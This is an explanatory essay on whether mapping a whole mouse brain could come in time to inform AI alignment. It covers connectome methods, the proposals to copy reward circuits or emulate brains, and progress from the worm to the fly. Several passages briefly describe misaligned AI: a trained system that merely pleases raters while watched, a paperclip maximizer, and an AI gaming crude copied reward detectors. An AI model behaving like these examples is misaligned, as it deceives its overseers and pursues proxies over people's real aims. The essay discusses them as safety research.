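# Will whole mammalian connectomes arrive in time to matter for AI alignment?

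## Brain maps, AI alignment and the question of timing

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a stated part of one, and the synapses between them. Researchers have made complete connectomes of a roundworm and the fruit fly, but not yet of any mammal's brain. The mouse will probably be first. Most of the reasons for wanting a mouse map come from neuroscience and medicine. In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), Abbott, Bock and colleagues hoped that it would help explain memory and disorders such as autism and schizophrenia. They also expected engineers to use ideas from it to build AI that learns from fewer examples and uses less energy.

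A smaller group of researchers wants the map for a different purpose: to help make advanced AI safe. A connectome completed after the AI systems it might have helped shape would still be a great resource for biology, but it would be too late to help make those systems safe.

### Neurons, synapses and the size of the task

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, combines them and sends out signals of its own. It receives input mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along an axon, a thin fibre that also branches and can cross much of the brain. A synapse is the contact where an axon passes its signal to another cell, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Some neurons excite the neurons they contact and others inhibit them, and human thought somehow emerges from the mixture, according to The New York Times (2025). *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain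 and Lichtman, 2026) describes the whole system as a relay from the senses to the neurons that contract muscles. A single neuron along the way may have thousands of partners, many of them far away.

Those distant partners make a connectome very hard to produce. Seeing single synapses and the thinnest axons takes a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres per voxel, known as synaptic resolution. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a voxel is the smallest cube of tissue that an image records.) Yet an axon may run for many millimetres, and a mistake at any point in tracing it loses everything beyond that point.

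The work also destroys the brain. In the usual method, researchers preserve the tissue chemically after the animal's death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces the outline of each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's errors.

The amount of tissue involved depends on the animal. The figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), except for the upper end of the mouse range, 500 cubic millimetres, which is a round number other researchers often use.

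| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Volume compared with the fly brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | not comparable |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–500 | 10,500–12,500 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million | 25–35 million |

The volume given for the worm is that of the whole animal, because its neurons are scattered along its body. Its nervous tissue alone is far smaller, and Abbott and colleagues estimate that a mouse's brain has about ten million times the volume of a worm's.

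Comparing neuron counts understates how much harder a mouse brain is to map than a fly brain. A mouse brain has roughly 500 times as many neurons but more than 10,000 times the volume, so there is about twenty times as much tissue per neuron. Microscopes have to image all of that tissue, however many cells it contains. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace because they are large and have complicated shapes.

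The human brain is about 3,000 times larger than the mouse brain, so "a whole mammalian connectome" means, in practice, a mouse connectome. Abbott and colleagues judged that mapping the mouse brain was feasible in the near future but mapping the human brain was not. They also pointed out that all mammals share many of the same brain regions and many of the pathways between them, which is why a mouse connectome matters to people interested in the human brain.

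### Three kinds of brain map

Newspapers and funders use "brain map" for several different things. One way to compare them is to ask what a researcher could learn from each about a single neuron, say in the hypothalamus (a small region deep in the brain that governs hunger, temperature, sex and much else).

A cell atlas catalogues the types of cell in a brain and their locations, but not their individual connections. Such atlases already exist for whole mammalian brains. According to the review *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), they show that the greatest variety of neuron types is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem, not in the cortex or cerebellum, where most of the neurons are. This finding is of interest to people who care about drives and emotions.

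A projection map also shows where the neuron's axon goes. A neuron "projects" to a region if its axon enters that region. Researchers can follow an axon across the brain with an ordinary light microscope if they have labeled few enough cells. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports that scientists tracing neurons of the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster in the brainstem, found the longest brain cell that anyone has measured in a mouse.

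Only a synaptic-resolution connectome shows which cells the neuron connects to. A target region holds many types of cell, and an arriving axon may favour some and avoid others. Suppose our hypothalamic neuron is excitatory. The projection map looks the same whether its axon contacts excitatory or inhibitory cells in the brainstem, but contacting excitatory cells activates whatever those cells drive, while contacting inhibitory cells may have the opposite effect.

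The connectome does not contain the other two maps, though. Electron microscopes record shape, and Jain and Lichtman stress that a purely anatomical reconstruction largely omits receptors, ion channels (the pores that set how readily a neuron fires) and the chemicals that alter whole circuits at once. A cell atlas built from gene activity holds some of this missing information.

### Alignment and transformative AI

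AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend, including in situations that nobody checked beforehand. It is difficult partly because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour by hand. They train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. In part of that training, people rate the system's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make well-rated answers more likely. Because people rate only the answers, a system that has merely learned what pleases the raters could give the same answers as one that shares their aims, for as long as someone is watching.

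Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne go further in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They write that such training seems to leave a model's inner drives untouched, and they compare the result to a sociopath who passes for cooperative. "Untouched" is probably too strong, since training changes numbers throughout the network. A safer claim is that good behaviour in training does not show what produces it.

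Transformative AI is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including research on AI. Forecasters also use several narrower definitions, and a date forecast for one doesn't apply to the others. The milestone matters here because AI that can do AI research can help to design its successors, perhaps quickly, and the people in charge may then have little time to rethink those systems' goals. Only alignment methods that exist beforehand will be available for the first such systems, although alignment research would continue afterwards and AI might even finish the mouse map soon after.

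A brain map might help with AI alignment in two ways. First, researchers might copy the brain's reward circuits. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, calls these the steering subsystem, the mostly inborn circuits that produce drives such as care for others. They might serve as a pattern for the signals that train an AI. Second, researchers might build a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal workings. Zanichelli and colleagues note that some researchers expect AI with an architecture like our own to be easier to align with human values, and a whole brain emulation would have such an architecture.

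### The question as three quantities

Whether the map can come in time depends on three quantities:

- M, the date on which the first whole mammalian connectome is finished;
- L, the lag between the finished map and its use in the design of an AI system;
- A, the date of transformative AI.

M and A are dates and L is a length of time. The map is in time if

M + L < A.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that M is 2036 and L is four years. Then the map is in time only if transformative AI arrives after 2040. If better microscopes brought M forward to 2033 and good preparation cut L to two years, the cutoff would move to 2035.

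The lag is easy to forget because announcements are about maps. It covers every step between downloading the data and changing how someone builds an AI: finding the relevant circuit, working out what it computes, checking that against living animals, and turning the result into something an engineer can train or run. L also differs between the two hopes. Copying the reward circuits would require understanding a small part of the brain, whereas an emulation would require a working model of nearly all of it, including many properties that the wiring alone does not supply. The same value of M can therefore be early enough for one purpose and much too late for the other.

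The three quantities are also linked. Software already does most of the tracing, so the advances that bring A closer should also bring M closer, and they may shorten L if AI systems become good at interpreting circuits. An early A still makes the map less likely to be useful in time, though not quite as much as it would if neuroscience continued at its old pace. The outcome depends on whether AI or neuroscience speeds up more.

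Nobody knows M, L or A with confidence, so a useful answer gives the probability that M + L falls before A and the likely margin. A margin of a month would help almost nobody, because developers settle much of a system's design well before they release it.

### When a connectome counts as finished

M means little until "finished" is defined. Making a connectome involves several stages, and people have used "finished" to describe the end of more than one of them.

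Imaging ends when the microscopes have recorded the whole brain, which leaves an enormous stack of pictures in which no neurons have been identified. Segmentation ends when software has assigned each voxel to a neuron. The data now look like a connectome, but they contain splits, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merges, where it has joined two neurons into one. A split can cut off the far end of an axon and all the synapses on it, and a merge creates connections that the animal never had. Proofreading corrects both kinds of error. Annotation then adds labels, such as each cell's type and the neurotransmitter it releases.

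In the fruit fly, segmentation, proofreading and classifying the neurons were separate jobs. After software had segmented the images of a female fly's brain, the FlyWire Consortium (287 researchers, along with volunteers from the public) spent an estimated 33 person-years on proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The researchers also sorted the neurons into more than 8,000 types. Work on the larval zebrafish is less advanced. Scientists published images of a whole larval brain at synaptic resolution in 2022, and software has since segmented them, but in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still expected the proofreading to take a few more years. The zebrafish therefore has a connectome if the standard is imaging or segmentation, but not if it is proofreading.

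For a mouse, the stages could finish many years apart. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a cheaper way to map brains, adapted estimates from the medical charity Wellcome for a mouse connectome made with electron microscopes: five years of imaging, two years of aligning and segmenting the images, and 7 to 15 years of proofreading. If the stages ran strictly one after another, the project could announce a connectome after 5 years, 7 years, or 14 to 22 years, depending on which stage it treated as completion. E11 Bio has an interest in emphasising the burden of proofreading, since its own method aims to remove most of it. But Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* also put the manual proofreading of a mouse brain at around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Better software would reduce that figure, and the stages can overlap.

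The wording of plans and announcements needs the same care. Marblestone and Payne promise a "fully segmented" mouse connectome, with labels for cell types and major neurotransmitters, by the end of a project's second year, but their timetable doesn't list proofreading separately. *Male CNS Connectome*, from the Janelia research campus in Virginia, uses "complete connectome" for a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, fully proofread by people. Both usages are reasonable, but their dates mark different milestones.

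M is therefore the date on which researchers can use a map of one mammal's whole brain. Microscopes must have imaged the brain at synaptic resolution, software must have segmented the images, and people or software must have proofread the result to about the quality of the FlyWire fly brain, so that at least 90 percent of the neurons are traced and linked to their synaptic partners. The 90 percent figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who use it as their threshold for calling a brain model "whole". The map need not include the spinal cord.

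One animal is enough, but its map alone can't show which wiring all mice share and which reflects that mouse's life. Even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring, and Abbott and colleagues expect every mouse connectome to be unique. Separating the two kinds of wiring will take more maps, and any time spent waiting for them counts toward L.

How long annotation takes depends on what the connectome will be used for, because there is always more to label. Some labels may take little work, since AI can already infer certain cell types and molecular features from electron microscope images. Others, such as how strongly a given synapse acts in a living animal, require separate experiments.

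## How a mammalian brain map could help align AI

Copying the brain's reward circuits and emulating a person require very different maps, and most other proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer don't require a connectome.

### Copying the brain's reward circuits

Training an AI on people's ratings is one form of reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it scores highly on a reward function. The reward function gives each result a numerical score, and writing it is the hard part.

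Mammals learn in a similar way. Some of the neurons that release dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, fire faster when things turn out better than expected and slower when they turn out worse, and the brain learns from the difference. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, points out that researchers have studied this learning signal closely but written surprisingly little about how the brain computes the rewards behind it. Researchers know a fair amount about the circuits for food, because obesity treatments target them, but much less about those for affection, social recognition and parental care.

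In Byrnes's theory, these rewards come from the steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs the reflexes that have to work from birth and sends the signals that determine what the rest of the brain, the learning subsystem, learns. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up about 96 percent of the brain, including the cortex and most of the cerebellum. It starts life producing nothing useful and learns from experience, whereas the genome lays out the steering subsystem in much more detail. On this view, squirrels and people have broadly similar kinds of cortex but learn different things, because a squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts and a human one rewards the approval of other people.

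One difficulty is that people feel innate emotions about things that did not exist when those emotions evolved. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work one admires. The capacity for shame is inborn, but no gene could encode a detector for admired scientists. The cortex learns that concept during life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it, yet something has to connect those neurons to the circuits for shame.

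Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make the connection. Marblestone explained how they would work for fear of spiders in a December 2025 interview, Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

1. A simple visual circuit in the brainstem detects something small and dark moving quickly toward the body, and neurons in the hypothalamus trigger a flinch.
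2. A Thought Assessor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Inputs that improve the prediction grow stronger and the others fade.
3. In time, the cortical neurons that represent spiders become strong inputs. If someone now says that there is a spider on your back, those neurons become active, the Thought Assessor fires, and the steering subsystem reacts although you have seen nothing.

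Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each tied to a different inborn reaction.

Compassion is a harder case because other people's feelings aren't visible the way a spider is. Byrnes proposes a mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). Inborn detectors for things like faces and voices switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "another person". Thought Assessors also trigger the signal when we merely think about someone. The signal briefly turns our attention away from our own bodily state. While this happens, cortical activity that represents a feeling tends to represent the other person's imagined feeling, and the steering subsystem can react to it as theirs. A further circuit makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and their suffering unpleasant, and does the reverse for an enemy, which produces spite. Byrnes thinks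 the same circuit also explains why we want to be liked. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about us, so we find it rewarding when the thought of us pleases them.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he is very confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and fairly comfortable with the attention mechanism. He calls the specific social circuits speculative, and oversimplified at best.

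Experiments support parts of the theory. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different set that controls mating. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. A reward signal can therefore depend on both something learned and the social situation. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. The hypothalamus and brainstem also contain a great variety of cell types, as one would expect if evolution built many special-purpose circuits there.

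None of this tests the compassion circuit itself. The mouse results show that the hypothalamus contributes to social motivation, but many rival theories would predict that too.

A connectome would make the theory much easier to test. Byrnes doesn't know where the "another person" signal is, but he guesses that it is in one of the small cell clusters in the medial preoptic hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating an inborn detector, such as the one for faces, then tracing its outputs and studying the target cells one by one. Each trace now requires a separate experiment. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A map would supply all the traces at once, although only experiments on living animals could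 show what the cells do.

A mammalian brain map would also answer simpler questions, such as how many broad kinds of steering signal there are and whether the prefrontal cortex is wired to auditory areas in the same way as to visual ones. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows the answer to either.

Byrnes wants the research to produce readable pseudocode for each social drive, which engineers could edit and build into an AI's reward function. Such a function would differ from those in common use. Mineault and colleagues note that the brain's reward has many components, depends on the animal's internal state, and changes over a lifetime. They add that many of the components saturate. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but much less so to one that has just drunk. Saturation could matter for safety. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns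 the whole world into paperclips, because each additional one scores as highly as the last. An AI whose reward for each additional paperclip declined would have less reason to continue.

Byrnes doubts that a sufficiently intelligent system would develop social drives on its own, because some people with very little empathy are highly capable. They can explain what fairness requires but are not moved by it. He concludes that these drives are an optional addition to intelligence, and that AI will lack them unless somebody works out how they function and persuades developers to include them.

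At minimum, this strategy needs a wiring map, at synaptic resolution, of one social mammal's hypothalamus and brainstem, and of the regions likely to contain Thought Assessors (the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the striatum). It could work without most of the cortex. Molecular labels, which Byrnes describes as a welcome addition, are probably close to essential. The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells well beyond the synapse, and a map without labels would not show which cells release them or have receptors for them.

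### The case for mapping five brains

Marblestone and Payne's IFP proposal would go well beyond that minimum. The five-year, $150 million project would produce complete maps of five brains from four species: a male and a female laboratory mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Marblestone and Payne chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs. Tree shrews are highly territorial, and are more closely related to primates than mice are. Naked mole-rats are eusocial, meaning most members of a colony help raise the offspring of a very few breeders.

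Comparing the four species would help because a single map would contain thousands of circuits with little indication of what each one is for. Suppose researchers compare the hypothalamus of a mouse with that of a prairie vole. Both are small rodents that have to eat, drink and keep warm, so the wiring they share probably includes the circuits for those needs. Wiring that only the vole has becomes a candidate for the circuit behind pair-bonding. A pattern common to all four species might belong to the general machinery by which mammals turn instincts into learned goals. A designer of reward functions would want to know about both. Marblestone and Payne also argue that studying several species would keep researchers from mistaking the peculiarities of one animal for general principles.

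With one brain per type of animal, though, the comparison can only suggest which circuits to study. Naked mole-rats differ from mice in many ways besides cooperation, such as living almost entirely underground. Researchers also can't tell from one vole which of its unusual connections all voles have. The two mice would give some idea of how much individuals vary, but they also differ in sex. Researchers would still have to silence a candidate circuit in living voles and see whether the animals stopped bonding.

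The plan includes basic labels for cell types and neurotransmitters, and sets aside time to label the reward circuits in more detail. It also includes a public event at which alignment researchers would search the maps for steering circuits. Marblestone and Payne are not neutral, since Payne runs E11 Bio, whose techniques the project would use, and Marblestone heads Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio. But the scientific argument for comparing species doesn't depend on who images the brains.

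### Emulating a person

Whole brain emulation would not require understanding how compassion works, because a faithful copy of a compassionate person's brain would be compassionate too.

Advocates have suggested several uses for emulated human brains. A laboratory could run many emulated researchers at high speed, giving them what would feel like centuries to work on the alignment problem. Governments could allow emulations but ban other kinds of advanced AI, so that emulated people did the work that AI would otherwise do. Or an AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, which might be useful even if the emulation ran too slowly for anything else.

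All of these rely on familiarity. People have long experience of judging one another's characters but none of judging a new kind of mind. Mineault and colleagues add that existing moral ideas would apply to an emulated person, and that an emulation that went wrong might at least do so in a recognisably human way.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) is sceptical of these hopes, largely because of cost. It estimates that running one emulated person would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even at the estimated maximum of five times human speed, an hour of the emulation's thinking would cost $4,000 to $16,000. Human researchers are far cheaper and ordinary AI is cheaper still, so emulations could take over AI's economic role only if governments had stopped AI development and kept it stopped. As a source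 of human values, emulations would have to compete with living people, whom an AI can ask, and with language models, which have already been trained on much of what people have written about their values.

Trust is the main reason for wanting emulations, and learning makes it hard to establish. A scan records the state of a brain at one moment. To run for long, an emulation also needs update rules, which specify how neurons and synapses change with experience. Without them, it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory. If the rules were slightly wrong, it might seem normal at first and then diverge from the original, much as long-term use of a drug can alter someone's learning, emotional control and personality. A scientist quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT observes that there is also no agreed test for whether an emulation is close enough to the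 original. Testers who knew the original person could spend a week with the emulation and still have little idea what it would be like after a year.

Even a perfect copy of a person would have human failings. People wage wars and favour their own groups, and a kind person might not stay kind after gaining the ability to think faster than everyone else and edit their own mind. Still, an emulation of someone with a long record of decency would start with a known character, unlike a newly trained AI. The safety case is therefore strongest if governments have paused other AI development for long enough to test emulations carefully, and weak otherwise.

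The strategy needs a synaptic-resolution map of a whole human brain, which has about 170 trillion synapses. Recording each synapse's connections, strength and type at roughly 100 bits per synapse would produce about two petabytes of finished data, and the raw images would take up far more. The map also needs molecular labels, because different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope. The update rules would need a separate programme of experiments on living neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that these experiments would cost about $100 million if a million measurements are enough and $5 billion to $10 billion if a hundred million are needed. According to *Building Brains on a Computer*, from Asimov Press, only a few hundred researchers worldwide are working on brain emulation.

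Under this strategy, mapping a mouse connectome would be practice for scanning a human brain. Scanning destroys the brain, so before scanning a person, researchers would want to test in mice whether they were collecting the right information.

### Safety proposals that need less than a connectome

Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways of using neuroscience for AI safety. Only one of them, building biophysically detailed models of brains, requires a complete connectome, and it is the same as the emulation strategy. The group is unlikely to be biased against connectomics, since the paper's fifteen authors include Marblestone and Payne.

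Five need no connectome of any kind:

- *Models of sensory systems.* Researchers record how neurons in, say, the visual cortex respond to images, and train a network to predict the responses. They hope that it will inherit some of the brain's resistance to doctored images that fool ordinary AI.
- *Fine-tuning on brain data.* An image classifier learns to give the right label and also to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture. This might push it toward representing the world as people do.
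- *Better cognitive architectures.* These are explicit models of how people reason, which researchers would fit to behaviour in a large set of experimental tasks.
- *An evolutionary curriculum.* Training would lead an AI through a sequence of challenges modeled on those that shaped animals.
- *Interpretability.* Researchers apply the methods of neuroscience to the insides of AI models.

A sixth proposal is to build embodied digital twins, which are simulated animals that have bodies and learn to reproduce recorded brain activity and behaviour. This does not require a connectome, but wiring data would narrow the range of models that fit the recordings.

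The last proposal is to infer the brain's reward functions, and it overlaps with Byrnes's. Mapping is one way to do it. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers observe behaviour and calculate what rewards would explain it. They could also work backward from dopamine. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons report a prediction error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the amount of future reward that the animal expects from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below one that discounts the future. Rearranging gives the reward:

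r = δ + V(now) − γV(next).

If researchers could measure δ and estimate V, they could calculate r without tracing any synapses. But they can't observe V directly, different dopamine neurons encode different things, and the signals vary with the animal's internal state.

Comparing AI models with brain activity hasn't identified the brain's objectives either. Researchers expected networks trained on the brain's true objectives to resemble it most closely, but resemblance scores on a set of nine visual benchmarks had barely changed in six years. In language research, a model trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. If such different objectives fit equally well, we can't tell from the recordings which one the brain uses.

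This is the best argument in the survey for making a connectome. Wiring is an independent source of evidence. In flies, researchers have already combined it with recordings and trained models to work out how particular circuits produce behaviour, but nobody can yet do the same across a mammal's brain.

| Strategy | Least brain data needed | Species | Molecular labels | Whole connectome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
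| Copy the reward circuits | Wiring of the hypothalamus, brainstem and likely Thought Assessor areas | One social mammal; related species and humans would add a lot | Close to essential | Helpful |
| Emulate a person | Wiring of the whole brain, plus update rules | Human, after trials in mice | Essential | Yes |
| Infer rewards from behaviour or dopamine | Recordings from dopamine areas, or behaviour alone | Mice, songbirds, humans | No | Helpful |
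| Embodied digital twins | Recordings of brain activity and behaviour | Small animals first | No | Optional |
| Sensory models; fine-tuning on brain data | Recordings of brain activity | Animals or humans | No | No |
| Cognitive architectures; evolutionary curriculum; interpretability | None, or behaviour only | Mostly humans | No | No |

### Language models are not built like brains

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and have no part that plays the role of a hypothalamus. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if large language models can reach general intelligence on their own, Byrnes's picture of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

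Byrnes replies that they can't. He expects language models to level off and developers to turn to systems that learn continually, build a model of the world and pursue rewards, as brains do. He still held this view when he revised his series in 2026. According to a summary of *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that benchmarks favor book learning and hide large gaps in the models' ability to plan and carry out long projects on their own. But language model agents have been getting better at such projects, so his reply is harder to defend than it was when he began.

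Marblestone told Patel that he does not strongly claim language models will fall short, and that his own timelines are "more in the 10-year-ish range". He also conceded that connectomics would not be very practical or relevant in an "AI 2027" scenario, in which AI takes over AI research within a couple of years.

A map might still be of some use to developers of language models, who also use reinforcement learning and so have to write reward functions. However, they don't have the problem that Thought Assessors solve. The brain's reward circuits can access learned concepts only through predictors, whereas a developer can have a second language model read the first one's answers and score them for honesty or kindness. Developers do lack a way to ensure that the system acquires the aim behind the score. Most people seem to end up with some real concern for others, and an explanation of how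 that happens would interest anyone training AI, though it would be much less useful to an engineer than a circuit ready to copy.

### Whether a map would speed up AI

A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and understanding the cortex might help developers build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

In 2023 Byrnes argued that connectomics still favours safety, because a map would reveal far more about the steering subsystem than about the learning subsystem. The wiring of an adult cortex mostly reflects what one animal has learned, much as a list of a trained network's parameters contains only indirect evidence about the training method. The cortex also repeats similar structures throughout, and neuroscientists have studied samples of it intensively for decades, so mapping the rest would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of different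 circuits that researchers have mostly ignored. Developers can build powerful AI without knowing how kindness works, so they have no commercial reason to find out, and safety researchers who want that knowledge in time will have to pursue it themselves.

Others worried about AI risk have argued that research aimed at whole brain emulation does net harm. They think finishing an emulation would be very good but getting part of the way would be bad. A project that had solved somewhere between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would know some of the tricks behind human intelligence but would not yet have a trustworthy emulated person. The knowledge would leak, and AI companies would be best placed to exploit it. Using machine learning to fill the gaps in an emulation would make matters worse, because making a model more capable is easier than making it more like a person.

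The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at emulation would probably do harm, and his opponents allow that connectomics alone might be an exception. They differ on how far to trust the judgement that a line of research is mostly good for safety. Safety researchers have made that judgement before and ended up speeding up AI, which his opponents see as a strong reason for caution. Byrnes thinks each case should be judged on its details, and that speeding up AI slightly should count heavily against a line of research but not always rule it out.

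If other supporters of brain mapping are right about what a connectome would do, Byrnes has underestimated its effect on AI capabilities. Marblestone told Patel that it would supply a huge number of constraints on theories of how the cortex learns. In its proposal, IFP promises a wiring template for energy-efficient chips, and Abbott and colleagues hoped a connectome would lead to AI that learns from fewer examples.

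How much this matters depends on which kind of AI arrives first. If language models become transformative, a map of the cortex will probably come too late to add much to their abilities, and a map of the reward circuits may not help much either. If brain-like systems get there first, both kinds of knowledge become valuable, and it matters which is acquired earlier. A cautious project could influence that order by annotating the steering regions first.

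### Mouse drives and human drives

Mice seek company and care for their young, but they are a strange model for a conscience. Byrnes himself has serious doubts about how well findings would transfer between species. He suspects that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

Even if a mouse's particular drives are the wrong ones to copy, its brain might still show how social drives work, since any social mammal needs some way to connect inborn reactions with what it has learned about its companions. If Thought Assessors exist in mice, researchers could study how they form and then look for the human versions. For some purposes, a mouse drive might even be the right one to copy. Mice have maternal instinct, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested as a model for alignment because it lets a helpless infant influence a far more capable mother.

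The plan Marblestone described to Patel would map a human steering subsystem as well as the whole mouse brain and the comparison species. This would answer the objection but make the project much larger. If Byrnes is right that about 4 percent of the brain lies outside the learning subsystem, that part of a human brain has a volume of 40,000 to 56,000 cubic millimetres, roughly that of a hundred whole mouse brains. If alignment requires a map of specifically human drives, that map will probably arrive well after the first mouse connectome.

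Human circuits also produce vices such as aggression and the pursuit of power, which Mineault and colleagues propose discarding while keeping the desirable drives. That may be difficult if drives share circuitry. In Byrnes's account, the same circuit produces compassion toward people we like and spite toward people we dislike. An engineer who wanted only the compassion would have to understand what determines which one the circuit produces. Even then, an AI that could never regard anybody as an enemy might be easy for bad actors to exploit.

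### From circuit to code

AI researchers can already inspect every connection in a language model, but they still can't fully explain why it is intelligent. Patel asked Marblestone why a connectome, which contains less information about a more complicated system, should explain intelligence any better.

Marblestone answered that researchers shouldn't try to explain everything a brain has learned. The circuit that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in somebody's cortex is probably too intricate to be worth describing. But they can hope to describe how the system came to be as it is: its architecture, learning rules and training signals. Steering circuits look like good candidates for this approach, because the genome has to specify them, which limits their complexity, and similar versions should recur in every member of a species.

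This is a reasonable argument for expecting short descriptions of steering circuits to exist. It is less certain that those descriptions would work in a machine. An animal's reward circuits operate inside a body, with hormones, hunger and a long childhood among other animals, and an AI trained in a data centre has none of these. Some of the circuits' inputs would have no counterpart in the AI, so engineers would have to invent substitutes.

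Powerful AI might also find the weak points in a copied drive. Byrnes emphasises that the inborn detectors are crude. For example, a spider detector responds to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still. Detectors for people presumably make similar errors, which do little harm in an animal that meets real companions every day. But an AI searching through millions of possibilities might find something that sets off the "happy friend" signal more strongly than any happy friend could. Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

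Researchers can study some of these problems before a map exists. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes presents his proposed circuits as illustrations of the kind of algorithm to look for and doesn't claim they are accurate. Rough versions would be enough for experiments with simulated agents. If agents with a made-up compassion circuit learned to satisfy it with dolls, a more accurate circuit might well have the same flaw, which would be useful to know before spending years tracing the real circuit.

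## What has been mapped so far, from worm to mouse cortex

The largest complete connectome so far contains about 167,000 neurons, while a mouse brain has roughly 70 million. Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammalian brains.

| Dataset | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Volume (mm³) | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | 302 | thousands | 0.002 (whole body) | Traced by hand |
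| Fly, half of a female brain | 2020 | about 25,000 | about 20 million | about 0.02 | Most neurons |
| Fly, whole female brain | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | 0.04 | Essentially all neurons |
| Fly, male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,691 | 312 million receiving sites | 0.08 | Essentially all neurons |
| Fly, female brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 155,916 | over 100 million | similar to the male | Nearly all neurons, some only roughly |
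| Zebrafish larva | 2022 (images) | about 100,000 | no final count | 0.08 | Under way |
| Mouse, piece of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 1 | Fewer than 2,000 neurons |

The synapse figures are only roughly comparable. In a fly, one output site usually faces several receiving sites, and projects differ in whether they count output sites or receiving sites.

### From worm to fly

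Researchers in Cambridge, England, published the first connectome in 1986, covering the roundworm's 302 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. They spent more than a decade tracing the neurons by hand and pieced the map together from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete worm datasets since then, from both sexes and several stages of development.

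It took more than 30 years to get from the worm to a large part of an adult fly's brain. That half-brain map, published in 2020, had about 25,000 neurons. A map of a fly larva's whole brain, with 3,000 neurons, followed in 2023, and one of an adult female's whole brain in 2024. A separate team had released the images for the 2024 map in 2018, and scientists and trained proofreaders began correcting the map in 2019 on FlyWire, an online platform. Getting from the images to a published wiring diagram took six years.

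Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, added a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Seven electron microscopes imaged the tissue over 13 months, and proofreading took about 44 person-years. *Cell* published the final version in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date, which is true among finished maps if size is measured by number of neurons. *Nature* published a similar map of a female the same year. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that 155 proofreaders spent a total of 38.6 person-years on the female map over about three and a half years.

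Because both sexes had been mapped, Berg and colleagues could look for the wiring behind behaviours that only one sex performs. They found 7,205 types of neuron with the same form in males and females, 114 that differ in form, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. Most of the differences are in the higher brain centres. Some of these differences route the same sensory information into circuits for opposite behaviours.

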